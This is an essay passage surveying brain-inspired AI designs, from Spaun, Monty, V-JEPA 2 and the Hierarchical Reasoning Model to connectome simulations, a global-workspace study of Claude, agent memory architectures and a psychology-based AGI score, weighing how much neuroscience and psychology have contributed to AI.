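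Spaun needs a way for neurons to represent structure, such as the order of a list. It represents each item and each position as a long list of numbers, or vector. To store "4, 7" it computes

FIRST ⊛ FOUR + SECOND ⊛ SEVEN,

where ⊛ is an operation that mixes two vectors into a third of the same length. Applying an approximate inverse of FIRST to the result gives FOUR plus some noise, so the model can look up what was in first place. A circuit modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, picks the next step much as a production system picks a rule. So Spaun is a hybrid in a second way, because its control comes from cognitive psychology.

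Some of Spaun's behaviour resembles people's. Its memory of a list gets noisier as the list gets longer, and it remembers the first and last items best. When counting silently, it takes about 0.42 seconds per step, which is within the human range. But Eliasmith's group supplied the rules for each task, so Spaun did not work out how to do any of them. A second version, described in 2018, has 6.6 million neurons and can follow new instructions, but it still works only with digits and simple symbols.

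The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit, wants to model the whole brain in software by dividing up the work. Yamakawa (2021) explains in *The whole brain architecture approach* that few people know both neuroscience and programming well enough to do all of it. The Initiative therefore has one group write a reference architecture that others can program from without studying the brain. The architecture consists of a map and a software diagram. The map shows which groups of neurons send signals to which, and its smallest unit is a set of neurons of one type in one region. The diagram gives each unit a function.

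A programmer can model the basal ganglia by turning groups of neurons into software components that each perform a computation. One component, based on neurons in the striatum, calculates the value of actions. Another, based on neurons in the substantia nigra, calculates temporal-difference errors and sends them to the first through a link that represents the dopamine connection between the two regions.

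Yamakawa acknowledges that neuroscientists have described operating principles for only a few brain regions. To fill the gaps, the Initiative's designers start with an ability, break it into smaller functions, and look for a division that matches the known wiring. Several diagrams of these functions can match the same wiring, just as John Anderson argued that several theories can match the same behaviour. Software built from a diagram for one task also tends not to transfer to another, so the Initiative plans to merge programs that model the same region. By 2021 it had begun applying its design method to various regions. In 2022, Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues proposed joining the parts in one probabilistic model for robots, but this too was only a design.

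The Thousand Brains Project avoids having to find a function for every region by assuming that much of the neocortex does the same thing. In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, the cortical column. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the research company Numenta, argues that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking the location of its sensory input relative to the object, and that the columns then vote on what the object is.

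The project's software, Monty, stores features at locations. Suppose it touches a smooth curved surface, which could belong to a mug or a can. It moves five centimetres to the side and finds a handle. The can has no handle, so Monty drops that hypothesis, along with any orientation of the mug that would put the handle elsewhere. Several modules touching different places can compare their remaining hypotheses and identify the object and its orientation sooner.

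In July 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in simulation. It recognised them at new angles, worked out their orientation, and learned new objects from few views without forgetting old ones. Monty stores a separate model of each object, which makes forgetting easy to avoid. It also used far less computation than the vision transformers they compared it with. These are strengths one would hope for in a brain-inspired design, but rigid objects are an easy case. Nobody has shown that the same circuit can learn a language or plan a business by treating ideas as places, as Hawkins proposes.

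LeCun thinks language models lack what machines need to understand the physical world. In 2022 he proposed his own design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The central part of the design is a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Other parts perceive the current state, propose actions, remember recent states, and calculate a cost that is high when things are going badly. A configurator sets up the other parts for each task. LeCun compares several parts to brain regions, for example the configurator to the prefrontal cortex and the part that calculates the cost to the amygdala, but he justifies the design mainly with engineering arguments.

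To plan, the system imagines several sequences of actions, predicts the states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on that each would lead to, and chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost. The world model predicts a summary of the future scene rather than every pixel, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move are unnecessary. One network summarizes the present and future scenes, and another learns to predict the second summary from the first. Training has to prevent the first network from giving every scene the same summary, because the predictions would then be perfectly accurate but useless.

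LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given a picture of the goal, it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never trained in, with success rates between 65% and 80%. For longer tasks, it also needed pictures of the intermediate steps. V-JEPA 2 implements the world model and simple planning, but the configurator, which has to work out what to do next, still exists only as a proposal. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models.

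### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The designs above are hard to judge because few people have tested which of their parts matter. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is an exception. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, based it on the observation that activity in higher areas of the brain changes slowly and guides faster activity in lower ones. They mention slow theta waves, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, and fast gamma waves, at 30 to 100.

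The model has two small transformers. The fast one updates its state *z*_L several times, using the puzzle *x* and the slow state *z*_H, which stays fixed meanwhile. Then the slow one updates once:

*z*_L ← *f*_L(*z*_L, *z*_H, *x*), repeated,

*z*_H ← *f*_H(*z*_H, *z*_L), once.

The model reads its answer from the slow state. An outer loop then repeats the process from where it stopped, up to 16 times. During training, the model gets a correction after every round.

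With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, an early set of the ARC Prize's puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also compared their model with the cortex of mice. For each module they calculated the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

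where the λᵢ measure how much the module's activity varies in each independent direction. Three equal values give a ratio of 3, while values of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1. The slow module had a ratio of 90 and the fast one 30. Higher areas of mouse cortex also have higher ratios than lower ones, by a factor of 2.25 compared with the model's 2.98. An untrained model showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and a separation by a factor of two or three could arise in many systems that have nothing else in common with a mouse.

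ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an independent test from August 2025. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which the testers considered impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The testers then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer version scored within about five points of the original, although it was untuned and used less computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

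Most of the score also came from training on worked examples of the test tasks themselves. When ARC Prize left out the other 560 training tasks, the model still reached 31%, against 41% with them. When it answers, the model gets only a puzzle's input grid and identification number, not the worked examples. It must have learned the rule for that number during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number is new. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the table of these numbers contains about 449 million learned parameters, which the figure of 27 million leaves out.

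*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) soon got better results with a smaller model. It replaced the two transformers with a single two-layer network and dropped the biological argument. It also explained the two states more simply, saying that the slow one holds the current answer and the fast one holds working notes on how to improve it. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters excluding the table, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first place in the paper awards reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

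Her tests on hard Sudoku puzzles are the most telling:

| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 87.4% |
| Tiny model with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| Tiny model with the original training shortcut | 56.5% |

The shortcut in the last row corrects only the final step of each module instead of following errors back through the earlier steps. Wang and colleagues defended it partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store and retrace all its steps. The shortcut lowered the tiny model's score by 31 points, so favoring biological realism seems to have made the system much worse here.

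That doesn't settle whether different speeds help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states into one, accuracy fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to use a single state by giving its 512 channels different speeds. Each channel changes by

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × (new output).

With *a* = 1, a channel keeps only the latest output. With *a* = 1/49, the slowest setting, an output still has 54% of its original weight 30 steps later. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of its channels. It beat Glass and colleagues' version of the tiny model by 3.8 points on Sudoku, and the published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues think slow channels help because they stop the network memorising its training puzzles, an engineering explanation that doesn't depend on theta waves. A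 third level doesn't seem to help so far. Neri and colleagues tried it in three models and saw no consistent gain, though they had so little computation that hardly any model solved a puzzle exactly.

Neuroscience deserves some credit for repeated refinement, the part that worked best, because Wang and colleagues listed feedback loops among their three inspirations, along with hierarchy and separate timescales. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes later analyses that attribute the gains to recurrence more than to hierarchy. However, engineers had been running transformers in loops since 2018 without drawing on neuroscience.

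Large general models have also overtaken these small ones. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a task. Checking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model cost $1.48 a task, but that figure included the model's training and Gemini's did not.

### How much of the brain must a builder understand?

Building a hybrid requires an account of each brain mechanism it copies, and neuroscientists find many of these mechanisms hard to work out. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows some of the reasons through an experiment on a simulated 6502, a microprocessor with about 3,500 transistors that ran early home computers and games consoles. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor perfectly and check their answers against what engineers already knew about how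 the chip worked.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Such a transistor contributes to some small operation that only Donkey Kong happened to need, but a neuroscientist might report it as the part responsible for the game. Other transistors switched more often when the screen was at a certain brightness, much as neurons seem tuned to certain sights, but these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. None of these analyses revealed the chip's registers, its arithmetic unit or how it fetches instructions.

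A chip differs from a brain in ways that weaken the comparison. Brains often keep working when they lose a neuron, and they aren't built around a central clock. Neuroscientists also choose tasks to isolate a function, which Jonas and Kording didn't do. Schultz understood dopamine by varying when the juice came and comparing the results with an existing theory. That is closer to Marr's advice to start with what the system has to compute. Neuroscience as a whole has few such theories. *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, maps 25 years of research and describes the field as thriving but theoretically adrift.

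Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks builders need to understand much less than this implies. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the neocortex and the cerebellum, starts life with no useful knowledge and learns everything from experience. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inborn reactions and supplies the rewards that steer learning. On this view, an adult brain is like a trained network. The program that trained Olmo is short enough to read, although nobody can explain all of the 32 billion parameters it produced. Similarly, someone could find the brain's learning algorithm and run it without understanding what any adult's neurons have learned.

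If this is right, many findings in psychology and neuroscience are irrelevant to someone building an AI. The builder needs the algorithm that turns inborn reactions into learned knowledge, but experiments mostly reveal the inborn reactions, in babies, or the learned knowledge, in adults. The small size of the genome, which Kurzweil used as an argument against Allen, is also consistent with this view.

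The argument makes the job smaller, but perhaps not as small as it sounds. Neuroscientists have to infer the learning algorithm from brains that are already full of learned content. Researchers also disagree about how much structure the neocortex starts with. Its regions have different inputs, cell types and connections before birth, and if those differences matter, the builder has to copy them too. The builder also needs the right rewards, because a system with the right algorithm but the wrong rewards might learn quickly and never become interested in language or other people. Byrnes's main claim still holds despite these objections, since a builder can copy a way of learning without understanding everything it learns. The same claim also supports the brute-force route, whose developers found a different learning algorithm without searching the brain for one.

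### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid even the search for the learning algorithm. Jonas and Kording's chip is a small-scale example. Enthusiasts had photographed a real 6502 under a microscope, traced its wires and built a simulation that ran the games. They didn't need to know what each part was for, only how a transistor behaves, and one rule was enough for all the transistors. But neurons come in thousands of types, and a photograph doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts or how it changes with learning.

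The mapping of brain wiring has advanced quickly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A year later a team led from the Janelia Research Campus and Cambridge released a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The largest comparable map in mammals covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The MICrONS project published it in April 2025, with more than 500 million synapses and recordings of activity in about 75,000 of the mapped neurons while the mouse watched videos.

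Simulations of the fly's brain work surprisingly well. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a simulated fly brain the same simple rule for firing, and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also fired, and most of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct. But the model doesn't learn, has no hormones or internal states such as hunger, and shows no activity until someone stimulates it.

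In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu works, connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. The brain model sent only a few kinds of command, such as turning or starting to groom, and separate controllers moved the legs, though many people online took the video to show an uploaded fly. The work is a useful demonstration that a wiring map can drive behaviour, but the simulation is far from behaving as the original fly would have.

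A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. In 2024, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex using 1.4 petabytes of images. At that rate, the whole brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take 1.7 × 10^21 bytes, enough to fill more than 50 million hard drives of 30 terabytes. People would also have to check the automatic tracing of the wiring, and this checking has been the slowest part of making the fly maps. Money and better microscopes could overcome all of these problems. It is less clear when anyone will be able to measure what each synapse does. Nobody has faithfully simulated the worm *C. elegans* even though its wiring has been mapped, which suggests that a map alone is not enough.

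### Do ideas still flow from neuroscience to AI?

The biology behind convolution dates from around 1960, and the work on dopamine, replay and the two memory systems from the 1990s. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, finds a similar pattern in the citations between the two fields. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), published in The Transmitter, he concludes that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, such as software for analysing recordings, while much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. In Duarte's view, the methods behind AI's recent successes draw surprisingly little on neuroscience.

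Citation counts can overstate the flow of ideas from neuroscience to AI. Wang and colleagues cite many neuroscience papers, so their model counts as a link between the fields, although its most brain-like feature contributed little. The counts can also understate the flow, because someone who uses convolution today probably won't cite Hubel and Wiesel. They are therefore better evidence about which ideas researchers find worth mentioning than about which ones work.

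A day later, The Transmitter published an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also holds a post at Stanford. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (Sussillo, 2026) covers how neuroscience and AI grew apart and where they might meet again. The magazine suggests in its introduction that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

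The short-term half is already happening, since trained networks trace the neurons in every large wiring map. The long-term half depends on whether neuroscientists find mechanisms for things that engineers still can't do well. The obvious candidate is learning a new fact from one experience and keeping it for years without damaging other memories. Every healthy brain does this, and engineers have had a theory of how it works since 1995.

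## Cognitive structure inside and around trained networks

Networks trained by brute force start from random numbers, without any theory of the mind, but during training they sometimes develop structures that psychologists had already described in people. Engineers add others around the finished network, such as memories and planning loops, and some researchers use psychological theory to measure the resulting systems.

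### A workspace that nobody designed

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and share one small workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, because all the processes can then use it, including those that produce speech.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. The list at first records little more than the token itself, and by the last layer it is a prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find out which words the lists at intermediate layers make the model ready to output.

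They measured how a tiny change in the list *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* affects the final list at that position or a later one, *t*′. They then averaged the effect over many positions in 1,000 passages:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*.

Multiplying a middle layer's list by *J*_ℓ converts it into the format of the final layer, where the model's usual output step scores every word. The averaging matters because a concept can have different effects in different passages. The concept of a spider makes the model more likely to say "eight" in a question about legs, but across many passages it mostly makes "spider" more likely.

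This method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for everything that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can represent together. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in that activity.

Researchers tested what the J-space does by changing its contents. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the directions produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

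The best evidence that the J-space has a special role in reasoning comes from a test of whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well. Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each hidden concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part usually held only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also kept the concept from getting back into the J-space at later layers.

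Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing in Spanish. The model also tracks how many characters are in a line to break the line in the right place, but that number appears in the J-space only if a question requires it.

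Like the workspace in the theory, the J-space has a limited capacity. While the model reads a list of unrelated words, the lens finds only about six of them at a time. If the list switches from animals to colours, the animals disappear within a few words.

### How close is the resemblance?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they also point out important differences between the model and the human brain. Loops between brain regions keep the contents of the human workspace active, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single forward pass. A conversation also leaves no lasting trace in the model's connections, so the model has no memory of its own past.

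Gurnee and colleagues also tested for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change that occurs in the brain when someone becomes aware of a faint image or sound. They blended two country names in the input. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated.

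Anthropic invited their commentary and two others, and published all three as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of the others, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for this strong. They are less sure of the second claim, that these representations form a single stream with shared machinery. The strongest claim is that the stream connects separate specialised modules, as in Baars's theory. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules. Butlin and his colleagues also note that the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model writes later, so it isn't surprising that those directions have wide influence.

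The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. Nanda says the core claims replicated, but the detailed results are mixed. Swapping concepts worked in a test with several languages and had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the step, so those results don't show that the model used the step. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and that the failures may have come from experimental mistakes or a weaker model. For now, the evidence that hidden steps of reasoning pass through the J-space comes mainly from Anthropic's models.

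If the finding holds up, it counts against the claim that a theory must come first, because nobody programmed a workspace into Claude. Nanda gives a practical reason why training might produce one. A model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down has to store the 7 somewhere. If many parts of the network may need such results, it helps to store them all in the same format. Training could produce this solution even if no psychologist had described it. Some of the resemblance to people might also come from the training text, which was mostly written by people.

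Baars's theory was still useful afterwards, because it gave the researchers a list of things to test. It would be much less useful to someone who wanted to code a workspace by hand, because they would need a rule for what enters it. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model makes that selection. They also take no position on whether the model has any subjective experience.

### Predicting brain activity

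Other studies compare the networks with the brain directly. Researchers record someone's brain activity while the person reads or listens to a text, and give the same text to a language model. They use part of the recording to fit a formula that predicts the brain signal from the model's internal activity, and test the formula on the rest. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) cites studies going back to 2019 that found a substantial match, and some researchers took the match as a sign that brains and models process language in similar ways.

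A formula of this kind can succeed for uninteresting reasons. If people's attention fades towards the end of each passage, their brain signals will change with sentence position, and any network that represents position can predict the change. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, checked for such effects in data from earlier work. Sentence length and position accounted for all the predictive success of untrained networks, which had been surprisingly high and had seemed to suggest that the transformer design itself was brain-like. For trained models, most of the match came from those two features and from static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

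*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) uses stricter tests, such as whether a model predicts a brain about as well as one person's brain predicts another's, and whether the match depends on a particular mechanism in the model. The controls could explain the results as a whole. According to the paper, such strict controls may also remove some real similarity, and the result applies only to the models tested.

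On the other side, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models trained to predict brain activity badly but still predict text well. They became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the paper concludes that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. That conclusion seems too strong. If word meanings account for much of the match between models and brains, as Feghhi and colleagues found, then training a model to lose the match could damage its knowledge of word meanings. The experiment is good evidence that brains and models need some of the same information about language, but they could still process it differently.

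### Memory and planning around the model

A language model alone can't recall earlier conversations or open files. For long tasks it needs additional software, and the combination is usually called an agent. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) proposed organising this software like Soar and ACT-R. The design, known as CoALA, has a working memory and separate long-term memories for events, facts and skills. The agent's actions are either internal, such as reasoning and recalling, or external, such as using a tool. The agent chooses an action by proposing several, evaluating them and selecting one, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes.

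These parts closely match those of the Common Model of Cognition, which is based on what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma share. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalents in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

| Common Model | CoALA | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Information for the current task | The conversation and the files the agent has read |
| Long-term memory for facts | Separate memories for facts and events | Project notes and other files it can search |
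| Long-term memory for skills | The model's parameters and the agent's program | The same, plus saved instructions |
| Perception and movement | External actions | Running commands, editing files and reading the results |
| A cycle that selects one action at a time | Propose, evaluate, select | The model chooses a command, reads the result and chooses again |

The biggest difference is how much happens in one cycle. The Common Model's cycles are short and simple, but one cycle of a language agent can include pages of reasoning by a network already trained on programming, law and cooking. The trained model therefore supplies most of the knowledge that Soar's builders had to write as rules, and much of the common sense that Soar lacks.

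Psychology may not be the only source of the list of parts. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a survey in which Mi and colleagues reach a similar list by comparing agents with ordinary computers. The text a model can read at once is like a computer's main memory, and a database is like its disk. In this comparison, agents lack a cache, the small, fast store where a computer keeps the data it uses most. An engineer who had never heard of ACT-R could have thought of giving an agent both short-term and long-term memory.

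CoALA leaves open most of how its memories work, and psychology could contribute more there. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that CoALA has no formal version of Soar's chunking and no formula like ACT-R's for activation. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA separates facts from events but has no different rules for updating them. Suppose a customer told a restaurant-booking agent last spring that her table was noisy and that she had a nut allergy, mentioning each once. The agent can safely let the complaint fade unless she repeats it, but it must remember the allergy until she corrects it. Under ACT-R's equation, both memories would fade at the same rate, so copying it unchanged would be dangerous.

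In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a small simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model. Each character stored its experiences, drew general conclusions from them and planned its day. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers interviewed the characters with different parts removed and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. The complete design came first. It did worse without the general conclusions, and worse still when the plans were removed too. The version that also had no access to stored experiences came last, behind answers written by people playing the characters. All the parts helped make the answers believable, but that doesn't show they would help a system do a job well, and today's models are much stronger.

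In a more recent test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token in Sonnet 4.5. This hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately. They suggest that the written steps substituted for the missing internal memory, much as paper helps a person multiply large numbers. Memory seems to matter for the newest systems too, since GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software for managing what the model keeps in context. But that comparison changed the whole harness, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from memory alone.

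Engineers have built useful agents from little more than a list of parts, because a trained model can make up for much, but not all, of what the list leaves out. Researchers still don't know, for example, which memories an agent should keep, combine or forget over months of work, and a better theory of human memory could help.

### A score based on human abilities

Psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by giving many different tests to many people and checking which scores rose and fell together. People who know a lot of words, for example, also tend to know a lot of facts. Psychologists treat each cluster of related scores as a sign of a broader ability.

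To turn this into a definition of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests of ten such abilities for machines, with 10 points for each. This is how the October 2025 totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 break down:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
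| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and none of them came from long-term memory or speed.

The total can hide a serious weakness. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, even though it could never learn a colleague's name. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the score is an ordinary average, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4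 and GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh because it would hide all of GPT-5's progress.

Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in using a theory that predates the argument about AGI, because nobody can choose the abilities to suit a favourite system. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to decide for themselves how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and equal weights are only one possibility.

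A harder problem is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful test of a person's working memory because people who do it well also tend to be better at following a complicated argument. A ten-line program can reverse a million digits but can't follow an argument. Test scores may not correlate in machines the way they do in people, so the ten abilities used to describe people may not suit language models. Researchers could check by giving the tests to a wide range of models and seeing which scores cluster. However, many models share training data and methods, so they would be a less varied sample than the people psychologists test.

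The objection undermines high scores more than low ones. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics may not mean it has all the abilities that the same marks would suggest in a person. Its zero for storing memories is easier to interpret, because an assistant that can't retain new information lacks an ability people use every day, whatever the test measures in humans.

Here psychology supplied a theory of human abilities after brute-force computation had produced the machines. Developers can use the scores to choose what to work on next. The theory doesn't explain how to build the missing memory, because it describes how people's abilities vary but not the processes that produce those abilities.
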